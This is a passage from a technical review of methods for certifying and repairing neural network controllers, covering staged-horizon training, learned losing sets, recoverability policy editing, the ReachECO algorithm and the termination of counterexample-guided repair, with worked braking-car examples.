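Without a losing set, training can use the bound-based losses described earlier, but only with a long enough horizon. Suppose the car brakes at 0.1 m/s² from the start. At step 30 it is 0.45 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 19.7 m/s. A loss that covers only those 30 steps is zero, even though the car crashes about 0.02 seconds later. The horizon has to include the time the car needs to stop, which is 50 steps if it brakes at the last moment.

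The gradient does reach the early commands. If the car brakes at rate $a_k$ during step $k$, counted from zero, the gap at step 30 is

$$p_{30} = \sum_{k=0}^{29} 0.01\,(29.5 - k)\,a_k,$$

so the first command has 59 times as much effect as the last. But a network uses the same weights at every step, and the gradient for each weight adds up the effects of all 30 commands. Braking at 3.33 m/s² from the start would stop the car at the obstacle, and so would coasting for ten steps and then braking fully. The first solution changes ten commands that were harmless. The summed gradient does not distinguish them from the commands that had to change.

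A longer horizon also makes the bounds looser. For the one-weight controller, the three-step interval bound becomes, at step $n$,

$$h_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1.5\,(1.2-\theta)^n + 0.5\,(1.2+\theta)^n\right].$$

At $\theta = 0.1$, increasing $\theta$ lowers this bound for horizons of up to seven steps but raises it from step 8 onwards, because the surplus width then dominates. Gradient descent on $h_8$ would therefore weaken the command and make the real loop less safe. By step 30, the computed interval is 150 times as wide as the true one.

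### Raising the verified horizon in stages

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train for short horizons first to reach long ones. They start with a controller pre-trained by *safe reinforcement learning*, which penalises unsafe states in sampled runs. They replace the plant's equations with a ReLU network that approximates them, so the verifier can bound plant and controller together.

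The program divides the starting set into cells, mainly along the variables whose width contributes most to an overlap. It then works through stages $k = 1, 2, \dots, K$. At stage $k$ it does the following:

1. It bounds the states that each cell can reach at step $k$ and collects the cells whose bounds overlap the unsafe set.
2. It trains the controller on those cells and computes the bounds again, until no overlap remains or it reaches a limit on the number of attempts.
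3. It stores every cell whose bounds come within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the unsafe set, together with the number $k$.

The stored cells act as a memory. A certificate for $K$ steps needs every earlier step to be safe too, and training for step 30 could undo what the controller had learned for step 10. Each update therefore includes the stored cells as well as the current failures:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\Big[C\big(\overline{\mathcal{R}}_k(S)\big) + \sum_{(S_i,\,i)\,\in\,B} C\big(\overline{\mathcal{R}}_i(S_i)\big)\Big].$$

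Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ rewards performance and penalises unsafe states in sampled runs, $S$ contains the cells that fail at stage $k$, $B$ is the memory, and $\overline{\mathcal{R}}_i$ is the computed bound at step $i$. The penalty $C$ is positive exactly when a bound overlaps the unsafe set. The program resets the weight $\lambda$ during training so that, up to a cap, the bracket contributes a fixed proportion of $L_{\text{RL}}$ and the bounds still influence training when the remaining overlap is small.

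Staging helps because each stage starts with a controller whose earlier bounds are already tight. But the controller from one stage can leave the system close to the unsafe set and moving towards it, as Wu and colleagues describe. In the braking example, the coasting car passes every stage up to step 29, and slight braking is then enough to pass stage 30. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by advancing several steps at a time.

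They also reuse earlier verification. The program stops at intermediate steps, stores a box and continues from there, instead of bounding all $K$ steps as one function. It computes gradients only through the last segment, so the memory it needs no longer grows with the horizon. The gradient of the bounds therefore omits earlier commands. With a last segment of five steps, the overlap at step 30 would produce no gradient for the command at step 10. The reinforcement-learning term can still provide a training signal for that command because it links later outcomes to earlier commands across whole episodes, but only for violations that occur in sampled runs.

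### Several controllers, chosen by starting state

A stage can run out of attempts, so the trained controller may not be safe from every cell. The program then verifies all cells over the full horizon and permanently assigns the controller to those that pass. It groups the others by the constraint they violate, for example one group for each obstacle, and fine-tunes a copy of the controller for each group. It repeats this until every cell has a controller that is proven safe from that cell. The system chooses a controller based on its starting state and uses it for the whole run.

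Using two controllers resolves conflicts that a single controller cannot. The one-weight controller could not keep the state below 1.25 from every start and also bring it from 0.5 to at least 0.63. With two controllers, the one for the lower starts keeps $\theta = 0.1$, and only the upper starts get a stronger command.

Wu and colleagues compared the method with six safe reinforcement-learning methods on five simulated tasks. The percentages are the share of starting cells that the verifier could prove safe over the full horizon.

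| Task | State variables | Horizon (steps) | Best baseline | One controller | Final method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 82.6% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 60.4% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 57.1% | 96.9% | 100% |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 41.1% | 74.7% | 100% |

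Lane following needed one controller, the car two, and the planar quadrotor four with fixed obstacles and two with moving ones. The baselines were provably safe from every cell for at most 8, 13, 14, 8 and 4 steps, in the order of the table. The final controllers had no violations in 500-step episodes from ten million sampled starts per task. Their average reward was comparable to the baselines' except in lane following, where it was 214, compared with 326 to 383 for the baselines.

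The verified percentages make the baselines look less safe than they were. On the planar quadrotor with moving obstacles, one baseline was safe from 99.7 percent of sampled starts over 50 steps, but the verifier could not prove any cell safe. That baseline was trained without the bounds, so much of the difference comes from how easily the verifier can analyse the controller.

Using one controller instead of several lowered results by 1 to 3.1 percentage points on the car and planar quadrotor tasks and by 25.3 points on the 3D quadrotor. Reusing verification cut the time for 20 training passes on one cell from 185.5 to 24.8 seconds for lane following at 20 steps, and from 403.6 to 49.9 seconds for the 3D quadrotor at 8 steps. At 5 steps, it made almost no difference. Wu and colleagues did not test the method without the stages or without the memory, so the contribution of each is unknown.

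### What carries over to repair

The paper's method for training controllers starts from a controller that already mostly works, so the stages, the memory and the reused bounds could be applied to a repair with little change. The loss would need an extra term or constraint to preserve the original behaviour, because $L_{\text{RL}}$ favours high reward even when the commands differ from the old ones.

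Assigning controllers by starting state suits repair even better. The original network can keep every cell for which it has a proof, and fine-tuning a copy cannot invalidate that proof. ISAR, by contrast, has to verify its protected boxes again after the search. However, the system must store extra networks and measure the starting state accurately enough to pick the right one.

The certificates apply only to the ReLU model of the plant, and extending them to the real equations would require a bound on the model's error. They also cover only short horizons. The quadrotor tasks use steps of 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps last one second and 15 last 0.3 seconds. A run could stay safe throughout such a horizon and already be in the losing set by the end. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than invariance, although the sampled runs stayed safe for ten seconds.

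A horizon that ends in an invariant set avoids this problem. Chaudhury and colleagues added a term to their CROWN-based loss that penalises changes between consecutive boxes from a chosen step onwards:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \sum_{t \ge t_{\text{inv}}} \lVert \overline{x}_{t+1} - \overline{x}_t \rVert + \lVert \underline{x}_{t+1} - \underline{x}_t \rVert.$$

With $t_{\text{inv}} = 22$, training produced a controller for a simulated vehicle whose box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22. Any state in the earlier box therefore stays in it at every later step. If that box and all those before it avoid the unsafe set, a 23-step computation proves safety for all time. The term only encourages this containment, so the tool has to check it. If training fails, Chaudhury and colleagues suggest recursive multi-step bounds or separate controllers for parts of the starting set.

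### Learning the losing set

Another way to handle large plants is to learn an approximate losing set. A *value function* gives the smallest safety margin that the system will experience under the best available commands. For the braking car it is

$$V(p, v) = p - \frac{v^2}{10},$$

the gap that remains after full braking, and the losing set contains the states where $V$ is negative. For larger plants, a neural network can learn $V$ from examples and from the equation that links its values at successive times.

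Researchers lengthen the horizon gradually here too, because the values for a long horizon depend on those for shorter ones. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) takes its training examples from model predictive control, which plans ahead by optimising a sequence of commands. When training reaches the end of the horizon that the examples cover, the program uses the learned function to generate longer ones. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026), on spacecraft docking with 13 state variables, pauses training at regular points so that the program can compare the network with planned trajectories from held-out states. The horizon grows only if the error is small enough, because errors at short horizons corrupt the values for longer ones. Stages in a controller repair could use the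 same kind of check.

Small errors in $V$ matter most near the boundary of the safe set. If the learned value is 2 metres too high for the braking car, the one-step test allows one more step of coasting at 40 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at 4.5 m/s. This can happen even when the average error is low. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) therefore trains on the largest error in each batch as well as the average, and computes a formal bound on the error. With a proven bound of 2 metres, a controller that keeps the learned value at 2 metres or more would be safe, though it might brake up to 4 metres earlier than necessary.

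### Recoverability policy editing

In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) use learned estimates to decide where to change an existing driving policy. They define the policy's *feasible set* as the states from which it keeps the vehicle safe forever. Its *recoverable set* contains the states outside the feasible set from which other commands can bring the vehicle safely back into it.

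Suppose the braking car's original controller coasts until the gap is 30 metres or less and then brakes fully. A car that starts 60 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s crashes under this controller, so that state is not feasible. Braking fully for the first seven steps instead slows the car to 16.5 m/s. The original controller can then take over and stop the car about 1.9 metres from the obstacle. The starting state is therefore recoverable, and the repair only has to supply the first seven commands.

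The edited policy has the form

$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s),$$

where the original policy $\pi$ is frozen, $\delta$ is a trained correction and the gate $g$ is either 0 or 1. To train the correction, Guan and Li define a recoverability score that is 1 in the feasible set, 0 in the unsafe set, and elsewhere

$$G(s) = \beta \max_a G(f(s, a)), \qquad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

A state that needs $n$ steps to return has the score $\beta^n$, so maximising the score gives the fastest recovery. With exact sets and the optimal correction, the vehicle provably stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a feasible or recoverable state. Even the exact method excludes some states from which another policy could keep the vehicle safe. In a simple highway example, a vehicle on part of the entry ramp could remain safe but could not return to the original policy's feasible set.

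In practice, two networks estimate feasibility, $F$, and recoverability, $G$. The gate opens when $F < 0.3$ and $G \ge 0.1$, and closes when $F > 0.9$. Both networks have to run alongside the policy, so the method is closer to a shield than to a repair of the weights.

One test case, replayed from recorded traffic, shows how early an intervention can matter. The original policy slowed for a red light and collided with a vehicle from the side at 14.1 seconds. The edited policy's gate first opened at 9.0 seconds and opened three times, for 2.1 seconds in total. These corrections made the car speed up and pass ahead of the other vehicle. The car collided when either the first or the second intervention was removed, but not when the third was removed. The first intervention ended more than four seconds before the time of the original crash.

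Guan and Li then ran 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs with a simulator. They compared the edited policy with one produced by conventional reinforcement learning, which updated all the original weights using the same training data.

| | Original policy | Edited policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally unsafe scenarios made safe | – | 117 of 244 | 111 of 244 |
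| Originally safe scenarios still safe | – | 1,451 of 1,464 | 871 of 1,464 |
| Total unsafe scenarios | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The reported 48 percent reduction counts only the originally unsafe scenarios. When the 13 that became unsafe are included, the total fell by 43 percent. Retraining repaired almost as many scenarios but tripled the total number of unsafe ones. This result is strong evidence against unprotected retraining, but it does not show how the edited policy compares with constrained fine-tuning.

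Based on the reported intervention rates, the gate opened in about 202 of the originally unsafe scenarios. The edited policy therefore never acted in about 42 of them, and in at least 85 it acted but didn't prevent the failure. The gate also opened in about 85 of the originally safe scenarios. If a run without an intervention repeats the original, all 13 new failures occurred in these safe scenarios, which means about 15 percent of them became unsafe. The original policy's behavior is preserved exactly while the gate is closed, but this depends on the gate staying closed where that policy works.

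The proofs assume exact sets, so they do not cover these errors. The feasibility network learns from simulated runs of finite length, and every state in a run that ends without a failure counts as safe. If the coasting car starts 70 metres from the obstacle, a three-second run ends with the car 10 metres away, still moving at 20 m/s. All the states in that run would count as safe, including the last ones, from which the car can no longer stop. A sound losing set rules out this mistake, at least for the plant equations used to compute it. With learned estimates, the evidence for safety comes from the tested scenarios, and a closed-loop certificate would require a separate verification of the policy, the correction and the gate together.

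## Searching for earlier safe actions: the ReachECO algorithm

Kresse and colleagues' algorithm, ReachECO, uses a verifier instead of learned estimates to decide where to change a controller. When the reachability analysis fails, ReachECO searches backward from the failure for other commands that avoid it, writes them into the controller and continues the analysis. It does not retrain any weights. The name is short for "reachability-derived engineering change order", after the chip designers' term for a small correction to a finished circuit.

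### One command per grid cell

ReachECO needs a controller that gives one constant command in each cell of a grid over the states. The forward analysis for such controllers comes from BBReach, a tool presented in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022). BBReach cuts each box along the grid lines, runs the network once on any state in each piece to get the command, and propagates the piece through the plant equations. The command for each piece is exact, so the network adds no surplus.

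With an ordinary network, that surplus can grow very quickly. In an example from Tian and colleagues, the tool Polar encloses the network in a Taylor model, and the error interval around the command grows from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth. BBReach verified all 28 of their test cases, while Polar verified 24, and BBReach's run time hardly depended on network size. However, the two tools analysed different networks, because BBReach works only on networks trained with the grid built in.

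This requirement excludes ordinary ReLU and tanh controllers, whose commands vary continuously with the state. It also means that if one state in a cell needs braking, every state in that cell gets the same braking command. A finer grid puts fewer states in each cell, but it also cuts the boxes into more pieces, which slows the analysis.

The controllers that Kresse and colleagues repair are logic circuits, which *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) introduced. The circuit compares each measurement with a list of thresholds, which form the grid. Layers of small lookup tables then process the results, with each table turning six bits into one. The number of ones in the last layer determines the command. On four of five simulated robot tasks, these circuits performed about as well as ordinary networks. On the fifth, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, the circuits'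 median score was 7,500, compared with 11,500 for an ordinary network. A much larger circuit reached 10,300. Training takes far more computation than running the finished circuit, so for now training is feasible only in simulation.

### A two-step search

The car-following plant shows how the search works. As before, $p$ is the gap, $v$ is the relative speed, and $a = 100$ m/s² is full braking. Suppose the grid cells measure 1 metre by 10 m/s, the original controller always coasts ($a = 0$), and the search can choose between coasting and full braking. The starting box $B_0$ covers gaps from 2.3 to 2.8 metres and closing speeds from 19 to 19.5 m/s.

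After one step of coasting, the gap is between 0.35 and 0.9 metres. Call this box $B_1$. Another step of coasting would bring the gap to between −1.6 and −1 metres, so the forward analysis stops at $B_1$ and the search begins there. Full braking from $B_1$ still gives a gap between −1.1 and −0.5 metres. Since no command is safe, ReachECO goes back to $B_0$ and requires two safe steps from there:

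$$\exists a_0:\; \mathrm{safe}(B_0, a_0) \;\wedge\; \forall B' \in \mathrm{Succ}(B_0, a_0)\;\; \exists a_1:\; \mathrm{safe}(B', a_1).$$

Here $\mathrm{Succ}(B_0, a_0)$ contains the boxes, cut along the grid lines, that the plant can reach one step later. The formula requires a safe first command and, for every box that command can lead to, a safe second command.

Coasting from $B_0$ does not satisfy the formula, because it leads to $B_1$. Full braking gives gaps from 0.85 to 1.4 metres and closing speeds from 9 to 9.5 m/s. The grid line at 1 metre cuts this box in two:

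| Gap after the first step | Gap after coasting | Gap after full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 1 m | −0.1 to 0.1 m, unsafe | 0.4 to 0.6 m, safe |
| 1 to 1.4 m | 0.05 to 0.5 m, safe | 0.55 to 1 m, safe |

Each piece has a safe second command, so braking from $B_0$ passes. The second command can differ between the pieces because they lie in different cells. But the controller cannot control which piece the plant enters, since that depends on the exact starting state, so the search would have rejected full braking as well if either piece had lacked a safe command.

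ReachECO stores every continuation that passed, so for the farther piece it keeps both commands. It initially chooses coasting, which matches the original controller. The forward analysis then finds that coasting from the farther piece leaves a gap of 0.05 to 0.5 metres while the cars still close at 9 m/s or more. Even full braking could then bring the gap down to −0.4 metres. ReachECO goes back one step from this new failure and finds that braking in the farther piece is safe for two steps. The repaired controller brakes in three cells, and the cars stop approaching each other with about 0.4 metres to spare.

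### From single failures to a repaired controller

The complete algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Propagate the boxes under the current controller until the command for some box is unsafe.
2. Search for other commands that give each failing box a safe continuation, at first for one step.
3. If a box has none, go back to the box it came from and require one more safe step. If a starting box has none, return "unknown".
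4. Store all the continuations found for each failure as a constraint.
5. Choose one command per cell so that the controller satisfies every stored constraint.
6. Resume the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

The algorithm stops when the analysis reaches the horizon. It can stop sooner, with a certificate for unlimited time, if all the boxes at one step lie inside the boxes from the previous step.

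Step 5 is a problem for a constraint solver. Let $w_{q,a}$ be 1 if cell $q$ receives command $a$, and let $y_B$ be 1 if a stored box $B$ matters under the chosen commands. The box where each constraint begins always matters. The solver has to satisfy

$$\sum_a w_{q,a} = 1, \qquad y_B \Rightarrow \bigvee_{a \in \mathcal{A}_B} w_{q(B),a}, \qquad y_B \wedge w_{q(B),a} \Rightarrow y_{B'},$$

where $q(B)$ is the cell that contains $B$, $\mathcal{A}_B$ contains the safe commands stored for $B$, and $B'$ is any successor of $B$ under $a$. The conditions thus apply only to boxes that the chosen commands can lead to. In the example, the solver ignores everything that follows from coasting in the farther piece once it chooses braking there. The solver first tries to change only cells that appear in the newest constraints, and it includes those from older constraints if that fails.

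The constraints can still conflict. For example, two boxes in the same cell might need opposite steering commands to avoid an obstacle. ReachECO then moves the current round's conflicting constraints back another step, since an earlier change might keep one of the boxes out of that cell. A constraint that begins at the starting set cannot move back further. To satisfy it, ReachECO may discard older constraints that begin later, but it never discards one that begins at the starting set. If the constraints that begin at the starting set conflict with each other, the result is "unknown".

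ReachECO can also learn parts of the losing set as it searches. In the example, both available commands take all of $B_1$ into the unsafe set, so ReachECO can add $B_1$ to its list of losing states. Any later command that leads into $B_1$ immediately counts as unsafe, which saves a step of searching. ReachECO cannot add the box with gaps of 0.05 to 0.5 metres, because braking keeps some of its states out of the unsafe set. An incomplete list does not endanger the certificate, because the forward analysis always checks the unsafe set itself.

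Merged boxes can contain states that none of the original boxes contained, so when a merged box fails, ReachECO repeats the last step without merging. If the failure disappears, ReachECO treats it as a false alarm and no longer merges boxes in that cell at that step.

### What the theorems guarantee

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems. One, the soundness theorem, guarantees that if ReachECO returns a controller, no trajectory from the starting set enters the unsafe set within the certified horizon. In tasks with a goal region, the guarantee ends when the plant reaches the goal. The theorem requires that the bounds on the plant are sound both at and between control steps, that the forward analysis reports every failing box, and that ReachECO recomputes every step a change could affect. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the search, so a poor search can prevent a repair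 but can't produce a false certificate.

The termination theorem assumes a finite number of cells, commands and steps, and a solver that finds a solution whenever one exists. In the proof, each failure produces a constraint that the current controller violates, so that controller cannot come back as long as ReachECO keeps the constraint. Constraints that begin at the starting set are permanent, so ReachECO cannot cycle forever even when it discards others. This proves that the algorithm stops but gives no useful time limit. The cruise-control grid has 82 intervals per variable, or 6,724 cells. If each cell can keep its original command or take one of 11 others, the number of possible controllers has more than 7,000 digits.

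ReachECO is complete in the sense that it returns a certified controller if the search tries every available command and a suitable controller exists. That controller must use the same grid and pass every safety check from the starting set, with the same plant bounds, no merging, and the final list of losing states. A corollary shows that the search only has to try the commands that this controller would give. Kresse and colleagues call exhaustive search "largely aspirational", and their experiments use between one and 11 candidate commands or the suggestions of a backup controller. A result of "unknown" therefore does not prove that no safe controller exists, because the grid or the plant bounds may be too coarse, or the search may have left out a needed command.

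### Patches that act in single cells

After the search, the repaired controller is

$$\pi'(x) = \pi_0(x) + \sum_{q \in \mathcal{Q}_r} g_q(x)\, \Delta_q,$$

where $\mathcal{Q}_r$ contains the changed cells, $\Delta_q$ is the correction for cell $q$, and $g_q$ is 1 inside the cell and 0 elsewhere. For the logic circuits, the sum adds the correction to the number of ones in the last layer, before the circuit converts it into a command.

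The circuit already compares each measurement with the thresholds, so the patch can recognise a cell from at most two of the resulting bits per state variable. It then reads the correction from a small memory. The patch runs in parallel with the original controller, so it adds no delay.

The command stays the same outside the changed cells. The patches need no band where the correction fades out, unlike those of REASSURE, the method in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*. A changed command can still alter trajectories that start outside those cells, but ReachECO's forward analysis covers the new trajectories before it issues a certificate.

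### Cruise control: the value of knowing the losing set

Kresse and colleagues trained five circuits for the car-following plant. Before repair, 12 to 33 percent of each controller's 1,000 sampled runs ended in a collision. The starting set covered about 96 percent of the states from which approaching cars could still avoid a crash, up to a chosen maximum gap. ReachECO certified all five controllers as safe for unlimited time, and none of the sampled runs afterwards ended in a collision. The mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, but this is partly because the controllers avoided the 2,000-point penalty for each collision, and it doesn't show that they kept their original driving style.

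For gaps of up to 30 metres, the time for verification and repair depended strongly on what ReachECO knew about the losing set:

| Information about the losing set | Mean time |
|---|---|
| None | 163 s |
| Learned during the repair | 29 s |
| Part of the set computed beforehand | 11 s |
| The exact set | 3 s |

These searches used 11 candidate commands, including both extremes. Without any losing-set information, the time varied by more than 100 seconds between the controllers.

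The search takes so much computation because braking takes time. At a gap of 30 metres, full braking can still prevent a collision at closing speeds of up to 77 m/s, but it takes about eight control steps. A search given only the unsafe set may therefore have to cover about eight steps, compared with one if it is given the exact losing set.

At gaps of up to 100 metres, the search without the exact losing set had to cover 11 or more steps. This was infeasible, because 11 possible commands at each of 11 steps make about 285 billion sequences. ReachECO could repair the controllers in 19 seconds when it tried only full braking and learned losing states during the search. Trying only one command requires an engineer to know in advance which command is the best escape, which is obvious for two cars in one lane but not for a car that has to steer around something.

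### How the alternatives compare

Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with four other repairs on the 100-metre starting set. Two of the four use NCubeV, the tool from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, to check a ReLU network against the braking rule. In the table, a state counts as changed if the repair changes its command by more than one millionth. The mean change is on a scale where full braking is 1.

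| Repair | Controller | Known in advance | Certified | Mean time | States changed | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Circuit | Exact losing set | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| BBReach and fine-tuning | Circuit | Exact losing set | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| NCubeV and fine-tuning | ReLU | Exact losing set | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| NCubeV and REASSURE | ReLU | Exact losing set | Not checked | 88 s, repair only | 1.2% | 0.003 |
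| ReachECO, braking only | Circuit | Unsafe set | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| STLGym | ReLU | Unsafe set | No | 47 s, repair only | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The most informative comparison is with the retraining baseline, BBReach and fine-tuning, because it and ReachECO repaired the same type of controller and had the same information. The baseline obtained its certificates but changed almost every state, and its mean change was nine times that of ReachECO.

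The result for NCubeV and fine-tuning is less clear. Retraining a ReLU network can shift its commands slightly almost everywhere, so a threshold of one millionth favours local patches. The mean change was the same as ReachECO's. The ReLU network also needed less repair, since it had collided in 12.7 percent of sampled runs, compared with an average of almost 25 percent for the circuits.

REASSURE made by far the smallest changes, but on only one ReLU network, and NCubeV cannot analyse the patched architecture. If REASSURE's output specification covers every violation of the braking rule, its soundness theorem might supply the missing safety proof, but Kresse and colleagues do not pursue this. REASSURE's patch had 2,350 floating-point parameters. ReachECO's patch used 129 lookup tables of 64 bits each, which take about a ninth of the storage if the parameters have 32 bits. It enlarged the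 original circuit by about 10 percent.

STLGym fine-tunes a controller with a reward based on how well a run satisfies a formal requirement. Here the reward was the smallest gap so far in the run, and each of the five fine-tuning runs lasted 200,000 steps. All ten checkpoints from every fine-tuning run still had collisions from starts near the losing set, so Kresse and colleagues did not attempt a proof. Driving performance also became unstable, which is less surprising because the reward had no term for comfortable driving. Both methods had help beyond the unsafe set, as ReachECO was set to try full braking and 10 percent of STLGym's training runs started near the edge of the losing set.

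### Docking a spacecraft

The docking plant has four state variables, which describe position and velocity in a plane. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit that tightens as it approaches the dock, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to 0.2 m/s. Some starting states are already close to the limit. The analysis needed more than 850 one-second steps before every box reached the goal. Kresse and colleagues limited the search by taking candidate commands from a backup controller that steers towards the dock at 0.15 m/s.

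| Controller | Sampled runs safe before repair | Cells changed | Total time | Lookup tables added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 0.25 h | 50 |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 0.38 h | 0 |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 1.09 h | about 6,400 |

ReachECO certified all three controllers, and controller 2 needed no repair. The patch for controller 3 changed fewer than one in 100,000 cells but nearly doubled the size of the circuit, which originally had 6,878 lookup tables, because a patch's size depends on the number of cells changed, not their share of the grid. A cruder method, which patches every cell in the safe region that could lead directly to a violation, would have added at least 120,000 lookup tables to this controller.

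No tool in the 2025 verification competition could certify the competition's own docking controller from its full starting set, which is smaller than the starting set used here. ReachECO did not solve that problem either, because the competition controller is a tanh network without a grid. The docking test also provides little evidence about deep searches, since only 21 searches had to cover two steps and none went further.

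During docking repairs, ReachECO saved time by resuming at the step where the last search had begun, even if a change could affect earlier steps. It issued a certificate only after a full pass from the starting set required no further repairs.

### Steering past two obstacles

In Car2D, where a car steers past two obstacles, 1,000 sampled runs were safe, but verification failed at step 3. The search tried eight steering changes and left the acceleration unchanged.

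ReachECO needed 1,358 searches of one step, 88 of two steps and seven of three steps. After 42 seconds, it had changed 39 of 40,000 cells and certified the controller. The patch added 76 lookup tables to the original 1,969. Because seven searches had to go back three steps, correcting only the last command before a violation would not have been enough, at least with the bounds used.

### Where the method reaches its limits

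Deep searches still take the most computation, and losing-set information helps most where an engineer can already describe the escape. All three test plants are small, with two state variables for the cars and four for each of the other two plants. On a larger plant, the circuit would not have to store every grid cell, but the analysis might have to cut its boxes into very many pieces.

The bounds on the plant are also specific to each benchmark. Kresse and colleagues chose fairly coarse formulas that a GPU can evaluate quickly. A new plant would need its own formulas, especially for the states between control steps. They derived the first versions of the between-step bounds with the help of generative AI tools, then reviewed them. The soundness theorem assumes that these formulas are correct, so a mistake in one could invalidate every certificate for that plant.

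## Whether the repair cycle ends and what its certificate proves

ReachECO always stops because it chooses from finitely many commands and permanently keeps every constraint that begins at the starting set. Retraining has no such guarantee, because the weights can take infinitely many values and an update that removes one failure can create another. A cycle of verification and fine-tuning can therefore run forever, even when a safe controller exists.

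### How the cycle can fail to end

For the one-weight controller, safety over three steps requires $\theta \ge 0.123$, and the task of moving the state from 0.5 to at least 0.6 requires $\theta \le 0.137$. Suppose each round trains only on the latest failure and overshoots a little. The controller violates the safety requirement at $\theta = 0.12$, so training raises $\theta$ to 0.15. The controller then fails the task, so the next round lowers $\theta$ back to 0.12. The cycle repeats without ever reaching 0.13, which meets both requirements.

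Training on all earlier failures as well makes this back-and-forth less likely. Training can still stall where the loss has zero slope but an overlap remains, as happened with the loose interval bound. There may also be no certifiable controller, because the starting set contains a losing state, the network has too few weights, or the verifier's bounds are too coarse. An engineer who sees only a long series of failed rounds cannot tell which of these is the cause.

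### Repair as robust optimisation

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied when such a cycle must end. A counterexample is an input for which the network violates its specification. They write the repair problem as

$$\min_\theta \; J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\theta, x) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } x \in X,$$

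where $J$ measures the loss of performance and $g$ is the margin by which the network meets the specification on input $x$. This is a *robust optimisation* problem, with one constraint for each of infinitely many inputs. The repair cycle solves it through a growing list of counterexamples:

1. Find weights that minimise $J$ and satisfy the constraint for every input on the list.
2. Find the input with the smallest margin. Stop if that margin is not negative. Otherwise, add the input to the list and repeat.

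If the repair cycle ends, its result also solves the full problem. The list contains only some of the full problem's constraints, so the full problem cannot have a better solution than the shortened problem.

Whether the cycle ends depends on where the worst counterexamples lie:

| Setting | Does the cycle always end? |
|---|---|
| Linear model, inputs from a bounded set with flat faces | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, inputs from a box | Yes |
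| Neural network, bounded input set | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded input set | No |
| Verifier that returns any counterexample, not the worst | No |

In the first two settings, the worst input is always at a corner of the input set, or the verifier can choose one that is. The set has finitely many corners, so the list of counterexamples cannot grow forever. For an unbounded input set, Boetius and colleagues construct a small network for which the counterexamples and the weights both diverge to infinity.

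The last row holds even for a linear model. Suppose the requirement is $\theta - x \ge 0$ for all $x$ from 0 to 1, and the repair keeps $|\theta|$ as small as possible. The worst counterexample to $\theta = 0$ is $x = 1$, and repairing it gives the correct answer, $\theta = 1$, in one step. A verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds could instead return 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each repair raises $\theta$ only to the latest counterexample, so $\theta$ never exceeds 1/2.

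These results concern a network's outputs, but the formulation also fits a closed loop if $x$ is the starting state and $g$ is the smallest safety margin along its trajectory. For the one-weight controller, the margin at step 3 is $1.25 - (1.2 - \theta)^3 x$. This is linear in $x$, so the worst start is always $x = 1$ and a single repair is enough. A controller with many neurons belongs in the "unknown" row because its worst start can be anywhere in the starting set and change after every update. The theorems also assume that every repair satisfies all the listed constraints, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

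The theoretical weakness of arbitrary counterexamples mattered little in experiments. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for aircraft collision avoidance, digit recognition, collision detection and database indexing. For the first two, repair was usually faster when the verifier stopped at any counterexample than when it searched for the worst one, although it often took more rounds. A *falsifier*, which searches for counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist, found them about ten times faster than either verifier for the digit network, and sometimes found larger violations.

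They also tried to repair 100 linear models from the database indexes with a solver that finds a repair whenever one exists. With the stricter of two error limits, 72 percent of the models met the specification in the end, which implies that the other 28 percent had no repair of that form. The two counterexample-guided methods in the comparison reached only 58 and 30 percent, so they missed repairs that existed. A cycle that fails to finish is therefore weak evidence that the problem has no solution.

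### Responding to an undecided result

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a closed-loop verifier that first bounds the whole problem. If the bounds prove the property, CLIPPER returns "verified", and if it finds a violating run, it returns that run. Otherwise it splits the problem and repeats the process on each part. It can split the range of a state variable at any time step or the input range of a neuron, and it uses gradients to estimate which split will improve the bounds most. If the bounds are still too loose when the analysis ends, the result is inconclusive.

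An inconclusive result does not yet justify changing the controller. The easiest next step is to search for a run that violates the specification, since one such run proves that the specification does not hold. Akinwande and colleagues identified four of their 12 benchmark specifications as ones that do not hold, using sampled runs as a cross-check. Tighter reachability bounds could not have certified those four. However, a search that finds no violation proves little, because random runs can miss rare failures.

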